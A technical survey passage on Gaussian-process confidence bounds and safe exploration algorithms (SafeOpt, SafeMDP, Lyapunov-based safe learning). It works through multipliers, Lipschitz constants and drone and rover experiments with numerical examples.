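A much smaller multiplier was available by 2012. Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (2012), contains results that imply the determinant formula derived above, but hardly anyone working on GP bandits noticed. Fiedler and colleagues stated the formula explicitly in their 2024 paper on safety in safe Bayesian optimization, by combining a theorem and a remark from the thesis. Their preprint omits the square root on the determinant inside the logarithm, though the next line implies it. The formula as printed still gives safe bounds, but they are wider than necessary, with a multiplier of up to 23.9 instead of 20.1 in the example below.

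Chowdhury and Gopalan reached a similar bound independently of the thesis in 2017:

βₜ = B + R √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

The bound applies in round t, after t − 1 measurements, and allows any conditionally sub-Gaussian noise. Because of how it is proved, it holds only for a nominal noise variance of λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of rounds. Chowdhury and Gopalan argued that the standard averaging step for functions with finitely many parameters fails in an infinite-dimensional space. They instead averaged over both random functions and an extra random number in each round, with variance 2/T. The extra numbers keep a matrix invertible when the algorithm tries the same point twice, and they account for the 1 under the square root.

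Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, showed that the double average is unnecessary. They apply the ordinary argument to the first N basis functions of the space and then let N grow. Their inequality is essentially the one in the thesis and holds for any positive λ.

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) made the 2017 bound computable by keeping the determinant for the settings actually tried instead of replacing it with the maximum γ. The multiplier is then known only after the data have been collected. This works in safe learning because the algorithm can recompute the multiplier before each new experiment. The multiplier in Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 version equals the thesis formula when λ is at most 1 and is larger otherwise.

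The 2021 theorem as printed leaves out the division by √λ, which matters whenever λ is small. Suppose f is zero everywhere, so that B = 0 is correct, and take one reading with normal noise of standard deviation R = 0.1, using λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The printed multiplier is then 0.31, which allows an error of 0.031 at the measured point, but the actual error is larger about 75% of the time. The 2024 form, which divides by √λ and also divides K by λ inside the determinant, gives a multiplier of 3.7, and the bound holds with at least 99% probability, as required.

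A related mistake is to compute β and σₜ with different values of λ. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the thesis bound with a norm bound estimated from data. Its multiplier matches the thesis formula for λ = σ, where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the noise, but its GP formulas use λ = σ². With σ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and 20 measurements far apart, the noise term is 1.0, when it should be 13.9 for λ = σ².

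### One case worked through

Suppose B = 10, δ = 0.01, λ = 0.01, the kernel has k(x, x) = 1, and there are 20 measurements. The determinant of I + K/λ is at most the product of its diagonal entries, each of which is 101, so its logarithm is at most 20 ln 101 ≈ 92.3. The logarithm reaches this value only if the settings are so far apart that the readings are unrelated. Adding 2 ln 100 ≈ 9.2 and taking the square root gives at most 10.1. With R = 0.1, the factor R/√λ is 1, and the multiplier is at most 10 + 10.1 = 20.1. With R = 0.01, the factor is 0.1, and the multiplier is at most 11.0.

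The next table starts from the case with R = 0.1 and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | β |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1 |
| R = 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 11.0 |
| B = 20 instead of 10 | 30.1 |
| δ = 0.000001 instead of 0.01 | 21.0 |
| 200 unrelated measurements instead of 20 | 40.5 |
| All 20 measurements at one setting | 14.1 |

The norm bound B enters one for one. For a fixed λ, the noise term is proportional to R, and in this case it exceeds B when R is above 0.099. B dominates when the sensor is more precise or the guess at the norm is more cautious. Making the failure probability δ ten thousand times smaller widens the bound by only about 4%, so an engineer gains almost nothing by accepting a higher risk on paper. An error in B or R matters far more than the choice of δ.

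More data raise β through the determinant, and how much depends on where the engineer measures. If all measurements are at one setting, increasing their number from 20 to 200 raises β only from 14.1 to 14.4. The posterior standard deviation at that setting falls from 0.022 to 0.007, so the bound narrows to about a third of its width.

Part of the noise term comes from requiring the bound to hold for every x and in every round. For 20 unrelated settings fixed in advance and a single x, the ordinary sub-Gaussian bound gives a multiplier of 13.3. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe also prove a bound that covers all x when the settings are fixed in advance, which here corresponds to a multiplier of at most 17.0. The multiplier rises to 20.1 when the algorithm chooses settings as it goes and the bound covers every round, and this is the only one of the three cases that fits a safe-learning run.

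### Why the multiplier alone is a poor comparison

The posterior standard deviation depends on λ, so a bound with a smaller multiplier can be wider than one proved for a different λ. The following table compares half-widths at the factory setting after 20 measurements there, with B = 10, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The calculation for the 2009 bound assumes that the noise is at most 0.1 in size and that γ is 10. For the 2017 bound, γ is 6.5, the largest value possible after 20 measurements.

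| Bound | λ | β | σₜ(x) | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | 1,148 | 0.022 | 26 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.1 | 10.5 | 0.228 | 2.4 |
| Determinant formula | 0.01 | 14.1 | 0.022 | 0.32 |
| Plain average of 20 readings | none | none | none | 0.07 |

The 2017 multiplier is the smallest of the three, yet its bound is more than seven times as wide as the one from the determinant formula. Almost all of the difference comes from λ. After n measurements at one setting, the half-width there is close to

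(B√λ + R·q)/√n,

where q is the square root in the determinant formula. A large λ inflates the first term. A very small one makes q grow, though only through a logarithm. With R = 0.01, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises β from 10.4 to 14.6 but cuts the half-width at this setting from 0.23 to 0.03. Far from the data the preference reverses, because σₜ is close to 1 for any λ and the half-width is then simply β.

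The plain average does much better than any of the GP bounds at this one setting. The determinant bound allows 0.22 for smoothing error there, but the exact expression σₜ(x)² − λΣwᵢ² shows that this error can't exceed 0.005. The GP bound also covers all other settings, which the average cannot do.

### The kernel behind B

All these formulas assume that f belongs to the RKHS of the kernel the engineer chose. A true function that varies more slowly than the chosen length scale suggests still lies in that space. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe state that their theorem still holds in that case, but the norm bound B may have to be larger, because the same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length scale. For example, on the whole real line, a bump with norm 1 under a squared exponential kernel of length scale 0.5 has norm 1.36 under one of length scale 0.2.

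A length scale that is too long is the more dangerous mistake. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe generated 50 functions with a length scale of 0.2 and gave the GP a length scale of 0.5. They drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements for each function and checked how often the function left its confidence bound. At δ = 0.1, two of the 50 functions did so more often than δ allows. At δ = 0.0001, 13 did. With the correct kernel, and a multiplier of about 4.2 to 5.0, they found no violation at all. (The paper reports a nominal variance of 0.5 for these runs, so the missing division by √λ makes the multipliers somewhat too small.)

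The violations appeared only with test functions built from an orthonormal basis of the space, which have sharper turns. With random sums of kernel bumps of the same norm, the wrong length scale caused no excess violations. A simulation can therefore make a bound look more cautious than it is, because the theorem must hold for every function within the norm bound, including those the random generator seldom or never produces.

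### Tighter bounds after 2021

The thesis formula for a fixed λ was still in use in 2025, and much of the later progress concerns long runs. Whitehouse and colleagues improved the long-run guarantee by letting λ grow with the number of rounds at a rate matched to the kernel. Their guarantee bounds regret, the total amount by which the tried settings fall short of the best one. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall approaches zero. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and five variables, the earlier analysis bounded regret only at order T or worse, which does not guarantee improvement. The new bound is of order T^0.83, up to logarithmic factors, though it helps little when an engineer has only 20 test runs.

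*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) extends Freedman's inequality to variance limits that the algorithm updates from the data, and derives a self-normalized bound that uses the noise variance. This bound helps when a sensor's errors are usually much smaller than their worst case.

Neither improvement changes the term B, which limits how far the engineer can move from a tested setting. Suppose the 20 measurements at the factory setting average 0.70, with B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and s = 1. The multiplier is 14.1, and the lower confidence bound stays above zero up to a distance of 0.044. With 2,000 measurements, that distance would grow only to 0.048. A norm bound of 10 allows slopes of up to 10, and a function that steep could fall from 0.70 to zero within about 0.07. With a multiplier of 2, the value many experimenters chose, the engineer could use the same 20 measurements to certify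 every gain within 0.34 of the factory setting.

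## SafeOpt and the first guarantees for safe exploration, 2015 to 2017

A valid confidence bound shows which settings an engineer may try. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, combines such a bound with a Lipschitz constant and adds a rule for choosing which setting to try next. Its safety proof takes only a few lines. By 2017, researchers had extended the approach to robots that move through an environment, where the proofs can require several more constants.

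### One round of SafeOpt

The user supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, the safety threshold h and one or more seeds, which are settings known to be safe. The safety function f is also the quantity to maximise, such as a patient's muscle response to electrical stimulation. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the interval μ(x) ± β·σ(x) for every setting, and keep only the part that lies inside all earlier intervals for that setting. The lower end ℓ(x) can then only rise, and the upper end u(x) can only fall. For a seed, the starting interval runs from h upward.
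2. Build the safe set. A setting x′ belongs to it if some x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Find the potential maximizers, the safe settings whose upper end u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. No other safe setting can be the best one.
4. Find the potential expanders, the safe settings x for which u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. If f(x) turned out to be as high as u(x), learning this would certify x′.
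5. Among the potential maximizers and expanders, measure the setting with the widest interval.

In one example, the settings are 0.1 apart, L = 2, h = 0, and the current safe set runs from 0 to 0.3.

| Setting | ℓ | u | Width | Certified radius | Maximizer? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | no | no |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.32 | yes | no |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.275 | yes | yes |
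| 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| 0.4 | −0.10 | 1.20 | 1.30 | none | yes | yes |

The setting 0.4 joins the safe set because it lies within the certified radius of 0.3, even though its lower end is below the threshold. It also has the widest interval, so SafeOpt measures it next. If the measurement raises its lower end to 0.35, its radius becomes 0.175, and 0.5 joins the safe set in the following round.

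Berkenkamp and colleagues note in their drone paper that the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so at first the algorithm does little besides explore. Once the edge approaches the threshold, the algorithm alternates between expanding the set and looking for the best setting inside it.

### The safety proof

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals are correct, and the proof is then an induction that starts from the safe seeds. Suppose the safe set was safe in the previous round, and let x′ be any setting in the new one. Some x in the previous set then satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, and so

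f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Hence x′ is safe too, and SafeOpt measures only settings inside the safe set.

Each assumption has its own place in this argument:

- The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition, which needs a large enough L.
- The second inequality needs ℓ(x) to be a true lower bound. This depends on the multiplier β, and therefore on the kernel, the norm bound B and the noise condition.
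- The third inequality is the rule for building the safe set, so it always holds.
- The failure probability δ enters only through the chance that some interval is wrong.

The proof doesn't use steps 3 to 5, so any other rule for picking a setting from the safe set would be equally safe, though it might be slower.

Sui and colleagues took their multiplier from the 2009 bound of Srinivas and colleagues, which requires noise that never exceeds a known size. Sui and colleagues first describe the noise as normally distributed and say they will relax this assumption later. But normally distributed noise has no maximum size, so their theorem does not cover it.

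The drone paper restated the theorem for sub-Gaussian noise, which includes normal noise, and for several constraints at once. A setting must then pass the radius rule for every constraint. The restated multiplier is B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter and γ the information gain. It is based on a bound that Chowdhury and Gopalan proved for a nominal noise variance slightly above 1. The drone paper's GP formulas use σ² instead, so the guarantee can fail. In the earlier example of a single reading of the zero function, with B = 0, normal noise, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 1.13 and the error bound at the measured point is 0.112. The actual error exceeds that bound about 26% of the time. A larger B than necessary can hide the problem, because it widens every interval.

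### Convergence to the best reachable setting

SafeOpt is not guaranteed to find the global maximum, which may lie beyond a stretch of unsafe settings. Sui and colleagues therefore compare it with an ideal learner that knows f up to an error of ε at every setting it has certified as safe. Starting from the seeds, this learner certifies every x′ with f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some certified x, and repeats this until it can add no more. The benchmark is the highest value of f in the resulting set. A larger L shrinks this set, so an overly cautious L also weakens the performance guarantee.

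The theorem states that, from some round t* on, the safe setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the benchmark. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, t* is the first round t that satisfies

t / (β²γ) ≥ 8(N + 1) / (ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)),

where N is the number of settings the ideal learner could reach with ε = 0.

The formula comes from a limit on how much the measurements can reveal about f. A measurement at a point with posterior standard deviation σ yields ½ ln(1 + σ²/λ) units of information, and t measurements yield at most γ in total. The squared widths of all measured intervals therefore add up to at most 8β²γ/ln(1 + 1/λ). SafeOpt always measures at the point with the widest relevant interval, and while the safe set stays the same, that largest width cannot increase. It must therefore fall below ε within 8β²γ/(ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)) rounds. Then either the safe set grows or it already contains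 everything the ideal learner could certify. The set can grow at most N times, which gives the factor N + 1.

The bound is useful only if β²γ grows more slowly than t. In the 2015 version β² contains γ, so γ² must grow more slowly than t, ignoring logarithmic factors. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition in any fixed number of dimensions. Under the improved rates for γ, a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν meets it only when there are fewer than 2ν variables, which means at most four when ν = 2.5. On a finite list of settings, γ eventually grows only logarithmically, so t* always exists, but it can be very large. With N = 100, ε = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 10, δ = 0.01 and γ held at 10, t* is about 23 trillion rounds.

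### The original experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, which ignores safety, and with Safe-UCB, which picks the point with the highest upper bound within the same kind of safe set that SafeOpt uses.

The first test used 100 random functions drawn from a GP with a squared exponential kernel, on a grid of 50 by 50 settings. Each function had 100 random safe starting points, and each run lasted 100 rounds. On average, SafeOpt came closer than Safe-UCB to the best reachable value. Safe-UCB sometimes ignored settings at the edge of the safe set whose values were barely above the threshold, although measuring them would have given it access to better regions. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely measured unsafe settings, while GP-UCB did so more often.

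The second test used film ratings from the MovieLens-100k data set, which covers 943 users and 1,682 films. A film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. The kernel came from a model of other users' tastes, and the algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated. For one user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score, SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB made unsafe recommendations very rarely.

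The third test used existing recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, so the algorithms did not stimulate any animals. The recordings covered 351 electrical stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. The aim was to find the configuration that produced the strongest leg muscle activity without trying any that produced too little. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB again explored much of the reachable set safely, while GP-UCB soon broke the constraint. Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to these recordings, but a physician treating a first patient would have no such data.

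For the random functions, Sui and colleagues estimated L from the slopes of several other functions drawn from the same GP. This gives a typical maximum slope but not an upper bound, since such a GP can produce arbitrarily steep functions. They did not report the multiplier β used in the experiments, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from the descriptions that it was chosen heuristically. Sui and colleagues also mention that one can drop L in practice and certify each setting by its own lower bound, as many later experimenters did.

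The random functions also show how large a valid norm bound can be. Sui and colleagues point out that every function on a finite list of settings has a finite norm under common kernels. But the squared norm of a random draw on n settings follows a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so on 2,500 settings the norm is about 50. With B = 50, the multiplier would be at least 71 before adding the noise term, and SafeOpt would probably never have been able to use its confidence bounds to move beyond its starting point. The low rate of violations is therefore evidence about how the heuristic settings perform on functions that match the GP model, and only weak evidence about the theorem.

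### Why assuming both B and L is partly redundant

The theorem requires the user to know both B and L, but for many kernels the first implies a value for the second. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, gives the short proof. Like the earlier bound on the GP's smoothing error, the result follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · dₖ(x, x′), where dₖ(x, x′)² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′).

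The quantity dₖ is called the kernel distance. It measures how different two settings are according to the kernel. For the squared exponential kernel with length scale s,

dₖ(x, x′) = √(2 − 2 exp(−d(x, x′)²/(2s²))) ≤ d(x, x′)/s.

A function with norm at most B therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most B/s, which is about 71 when B = 10 and s = 0.141.

The function f(x) = (Bx/s)·exp(−x²/(2s²)) reaches this limit, with norm B and slope B/s at zero. With the same B and s, it climbs from −6.1 to 6.1 over a distance of 0.28. Most functions of norm 10 are far less steep, because their norm comes from many small features instead of one steep rise. A sum of 100 kernel bumps of height 1, placed too far apart to overlap, also has norm 10, but its steepest slope is only 4.3. From a setting with a lower bound of 0.6 and a threshold of 0, the engineer could certify a radius of 0.14 using the true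 constant of 4.3, but less than 0.01 using B/s. The gap is similar for the random functions on the 50 by 50 grid, whose norm of 50 allows slopes of up to 50/s but whose steepest slopes are typically only a few times 1/s.

An L derived from B adds almost nothing to the confidence bound, which already uses B. In the earlier example of 20 measurements at the factory setting, with B = 10 and s = 1, the lower confidence bound is 0.38 at the factory setting and stays above zero up to a distance of 0.044. The radius rule with L = B/s = 10 reaches a distance of 0.38/10 = 0.038. If the engineer knows from the mechanics of the arm that L = 2, the rule reaches 0.38/2 = 0.19. A separate L is therefore useful when it comes from knowledge that B doesn't already include. It also adds a risk, because a value that is too low breaks the first inequality of the safety proof, however large B is.

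The convergence proof also uses L to define what the ideal learner can reach. Berkenkamp and colleagues note in the drone paper that the algorithm stays safe without L, but that it is then difficult to prove it explores everything it safely could.

For some kernels, the norm bound B does not limit a function's slope. Fiedler warns that functions in the RKHS of a Lipschitz kernel need not be Lipschitz. The kernel exp(−d/s) is an example. For nearby points its kernel distance is about √(2d/s), which shrinks much more slowly than d, and some functions of finite norm have slopes that are unbounded in places. With this kernel, L must be assumed separately.

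### Systems that move

SafeOpt assumes that the last setting tested does not limit which settings can be tried next. A drone that returns to its starting position between tests fits this assumption, but a robot exploring unfamiliar ground does not, because it has to travel to each new place over safe ground and must not enter a place it cannot leave.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted SafeOpt to this case. A Markov decision process is a model of a system with a set of states, in which each action moves the system from one state to another. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where every action leads but does not know which states are safe. It enters a state only if three conditions hold:

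1. The radius rule certifies the state, with the same lower bounds and the same L as in SafeOpt.
2. The robot can reach it from a state it has already cleared.
3. From there, the robot can return to the cleared states along certified states only.

Among the states that meet these conditions and could expand the safe set, SafeMDP picks the one with the widest interval and takes the shortest safe path to it. The theorem again guarantees safety with probability at least 1 − δ and exploration of everything safely reachable, up to an error of ε. Because the movements between states are known, the theorem needs no constants beyond those of SafeOpt.

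Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using a 120 by 70 metre height map of Mars with a planar area, a hill and a crater. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety threshold at 25°. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without an unsafe action. The rover soon got stuck when they removed the return condition, and it eventually attempted too steep a slope at the crater's edge when they removed the safety condition.

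In these runs, the researchers replaced the theorem's multiplier with a constant, √2 (about 1.41) in the paper's notation, and used L only to find potential expanders. They also reported having to tune the kernel's parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration on the one-metre grid. Such tuning is possible on a recorded map but not with a rover on unknown terrain.

### Unknown dynamics

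On many robots, the effect of an action is unknown. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) covers this harder case. Let z be the state of the system, u the action, and F(z, u) the next state. A policy π picks the action u = π(z). The engineer knows an approximate model of F, and a GP learns the difference between the model and the real system. Safety here means the system can always return to its goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright.

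The proof uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like the energy of a ball in a bowl. If v decreases at each step from any state where v(z) ≤ c, a system that starts in one of these states stays among them and ends up at the goal. The GP gives an upper confidence bound on v after the next step, so the algorithm can check that v decreases even though F is uncertain.

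A computer can run this check only at finitely many grid points. Suppose every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes the action by at most L_π·τ, where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. The next state then changes by at most L_F(1 + L_π)τ, and v at the next state by L_v times as much. The current value of v changes by at most L_v·τ. If v falls by more than

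[L_v · L_F · (1 + L_π) + L_v] · τ

at every grid point, it therefore falls everywhere in between. With L_v = 1, L_F = 1.1, L_π = 2 and τ = 0.01, the required fall is 0.043. An aggressive policy with L_π = 10 raises it to 0.131. Near the goal v is smaller than this margin, so no fall can be large enough, and the method relies on an initial policy already known to work there.

The user needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the policy and the Lyapunov function, plus a norm bound and a noise parameter for the GP. The policy's constant is the easiest to control, because the engineer designs the policy and can limit its steepness. The constant for the dynamics poses the same difficulty as L in SafeOpt.

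Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the 2017 method on a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The approximate model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a small neural network. After 50 measurements, the region the algorithm classified as safe had grown substantially and still lay inside the true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. The researchers fixed the multiplier at 2 because the theoretical bounds were too conservative. They note that this value covers each state separately instead of all states jointly, so the joint guarantee does not apply to the experiment.

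### How errors grow over a horizon

The 2017 check looks one step ahead. A robot that plans a path around an obstacle must predict many steps, and each prediction starts from the error of the last one. Suppose the model is wrong by at most e in each step, and that one step under the policy can stretch a gap between two states by a factor of at most L. If the gap between the planned and true paths is g now, it is at most L·g + e after the next step. Starting from no gap, it is after H steps at most

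e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

The next table gives the factor that multiplies the one-step error e.

| L per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 16 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 113 | 6,649 |

If the Lipschitz constant L is 1.1, an error of one centimetre per step can grow to 16 centimetres after ten steps. If L is 1.5, it can grow to more than a metre. If L is below 1, the total error stays bounded over any number of steps.

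Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) use this sum in the proofs of *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, with the bound L ≤ L_F(1 + L_π) for the system under its policy. This bound does not account for feedback shrinking deviations. For example, suppose the system is F(z, u) = z + u, the policy is u = −0.5z, and distances are measured by adding the changes in state and action. Then L_F = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so the bound is 1.5 and the factor after ten steps is 113. But each step actually halves any gap between states, so the factor never exceeds 2.

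Prajapat and colleagues avoid using this sum for safety. Their algorithm keeps a set of all dynamics that fit the confidence bounds, and it runs a policy only if the system would obey the constraints and return to a safe region under all of them. Safety therefore depends on the norm bound B, a hard limit on the noise, and the noise's sub-Gaussian parameter. The multiplier is the determinant formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. It uses the same noise variance as the GP formulas, which removes the mismatch in the drone paper. Their practical version approximates the set of dynamics with a finite number of random samples.

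The Lipschitz constants also affect the guarantee that the algorithm will learn enough. To know the dynamics along a whole planned path, the algorithm must measure them more accurately at single points, and the bound on the number of planning rounds grows with the inverse square of the error allowed there. Suppose there is no noise, the horizon is ten steps, and the width of the confidence interval has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Allowing for the growing gap then multiplies the bound by about 290 for L = 1.1 and by about 13,000 for L = 1.5, ignoring changes in β and γ. Noise also limits the accuracy that can be guaranteed. If each step can add a disturbance of 0.001 and L = 1.5, the algorithm is not guaranteed to reduce the interval width along the path below 0.113.

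In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the exponential growth by making a stronger assumption, that random disturbances of the system are exactly normal with a known standard deviation σ. They say the growth would return if the noise were only sub-Gaussian. Two normal distributions with the same spread and slightly different centres largely overlap, so an error of ζ in the predicted next state changes the probability of any outcome by at most about ζ/σ. These changes add up over the steps instead of multiplying. For a system with one state variable, if each of T steps has a cost of at most C, the expected total cost is wrong by at most ζT²C/σ. The algorithm tightens its safety limit by this amount.

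The margin grows with the square of the horizon and also grows as the noise shrinks. With T = 10, C = 1 and ζ = 0.001, the margin is 1 for σ = 0.1. For σ = 0.01 it is 10, which equals the largest possible total cost, so the guarantee is useless at that noise level. The constraint is also weaker than SafeOpt's because it limits only the expected cost of an episode, and a single episode may exceed the limit.

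Vignola and colleagues replace the set of all plausible dynamics with random samples from the GP, and prove that with enough samples at least one is close to the true system. The required number grows exponentially with B², where B is the norm bound. For B = 10, δ = 0.01 and one state variable, it is more than 10²² for any ζ. They acknowledge that the worst-case number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. In a test on a remote-controlled racing car, they replaced the GP with a group of neural networks first trained on recorded drives. Over three repetitions, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit, while a version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher collision costs. The theorem does not cover the networks, because they have no kernel and therefore no norm bound.

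## Why experiments used a fixed multiplier, 2016 to 2022

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, a small drone, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They set the multiplier β to 2 instead of using its theoretical value. They determined which settings were safe from the Gaussian process (GP) alone, without a Lipschitz constant. The drone completed its tuning without a failure. Nearly a decade later, Fiedler and colleagues wrote that every implementation of a SafeOpt-type algorithm they knew of had used heuristics instead of the theoretical bounds.

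### The drone flights

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre to a new position. The researchers tuned two gains of its position controller, one that set how strongly the drone reacted to a position error and one that damped its speed. This controller sent its commands to a proprietary onboard controller, so the researchers had no accurate model from which to calculate the best gains. After each five-second flight they computed the performance f, which was lower when the position error, speed, tilt and control effort were larger.

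A flight counted as safe if its performance was not much worse than that of the initial controller, which was stable but poor. The threshold could not equal the initial performance, because the algorithm would then have been unable to certify any neighbouring setting. The researchers seem to have intended a gap of 5% of the initial cost. (The printed formula has the opposite sign and puts the initial controller itself 5% below the threshold.)

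The algorithm chose from a grid of 100 by 100 gain pairs between −0.6 and 0.1, starting with both gains at −0.4. The grid deliberately included positive gains, which were certain to crash the drone. The GP had these settings:

- a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 3/2
- a length scale of 0.05 for both gains
- a prior standard deviation (the GP's standard deviation before any data) of 5% of the initial cost
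- a noise standard deviation of 10% of the initial cost, mainly to cover differences in the drone's starting position.

The researchers fixed all of these before the first flight. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper that fitting the kernel while the algorithm is still choosing its data can produce intervals that do not contain the true function.

In 30 flights, the drone's performance never fell below the threshold. The first few flights tested gains close to the initial ones, the next tested a wider range to enlarge the safe set, and later flights tested gains near the best ones. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer, which picks informative settings without regard to safety, would have started with both gains at 0.1, where the drone is unstable.

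The 2016 paper reports further flights with a nonlinear controller. At first the researchers again defined safety through performance, this time measured by tracking error alone. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which amplified the measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. A larger multiplier would not have removed the cause, because tracking error alone was the wrong measure of safety. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the angular velocity, and the search stopped before exceeding it. With the same limit and one on tracking error, the drone learned to fly circles at 1 metre per second and later at 1.8, trying only safe settings.

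### Certifying settings without L

The original SafeOpt certifies a setting if a safe neighbour's lower bound is high enough to absorb the steepest possible drop between them. The drone version certifies a setting x if its own lower bound is high enough:

μₜ(x) − β·σₜ(x) ≥ h.

The 2015 paper calls the Lipschitz constant L "an additional tuning parameter" in practical applications. The 2016 paper adds that the kernel already contains a smoothness assumption, which is easier to specify than L. Bottero and colleagues objected in 2022 that L is one more critical hyperparameter for the user to set.

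SafeOpt also used L to find potential expanders, the safe settings whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. The drone version instead simulates a measurement at x by adding a value at the upper end of its interval, recomputing the GP and checking whether any new setting counts as safe. Since this is slow, the algorithm checks only settings whose intervals are wider than those of every potential maximizer, starting with the widest, and stops at the first expander.

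Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the version without L is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If every confidence interval is correct, a setting whose lower bound clears the threshold is safe. But the intervals are correct with that probability only under the earlier assumptions. The user still needs a safe starting point, a valid norm bound B, sub-Gaussian noise with a known parameter, and the theoretical multiplier computed from them. The drone flew with β fixed at 2, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

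### Why the theoretical multiplier was unusable

With the drone's settings, a theoretical multiplier would have allowed little exploration. At any point, |f| is at most its norm times the prior standard deviation. Suppose a crash setting on the grid has twice the cost of the initial controller. Then f is about 20 prior standard deviations below zero there, so B and the multiplier must both be at least about 20.

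The initial controller was meant to be about one prior standard deviation above the threshold. With a multiplier of 20, even perfect measurements would certify only gains within 0.0015 of the initial ones. Neighbouring grid points were 0.007 apart, so the drone would never have left its initial gains. A multiplier of 2 would extend the distance to 0.016, enough for two grid steps. Removing the known crash settings from the grid, as the researchers recommend in practice, would reduce B, but by an unknown amount.

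The formula also contains the information gain γ, but Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the user can replace it with the information gathered so far without losing the guarantee. That left B as the main obstacle, because the user can't measure it or look it up in a data sheet.

Neither drone paper derives the value 2. Its appeal is probably the familiar 95% rule for normal distributions.

### What the 95% refers to

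If f is a random draw from the GP, then after any set of measurements f(x) has a normal distribution with mean μₜ(x) and standard deviation σₜ(x). The probability that f(x) falls below the lower end of a two-standard-deviation interval is therefore 2.3%. This holds even when the algorithm chooses x based on the data, because the distribution is already conditioned on those data. Berkenkamp and colleagues accordingly say that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability per iteration rather than over the whole run.

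The difference matters because SafeOpt often tries settings at the edge of the safe set. The table gives the risk for one trial whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold, and for 30 such trials, assuming independent errors. The last column uses the earlier robot arm example, with a single reading of 0.70 at the factory setting, s = 1 and λ = 0.01.

| Multiplier | Risk of one trial | Risk over 30 trials | Certified distance for the arm |
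|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 4% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.14 |

The risk in real runs is lower than the third column shows, because many trials have lower bounds well above the threshold and errors at neighbouring settings mostly occur together. Raising the multiplier also quickly reduces exploration. With a multiplier of 7, a single reading would not be enough to certify even the factory setting as safe.

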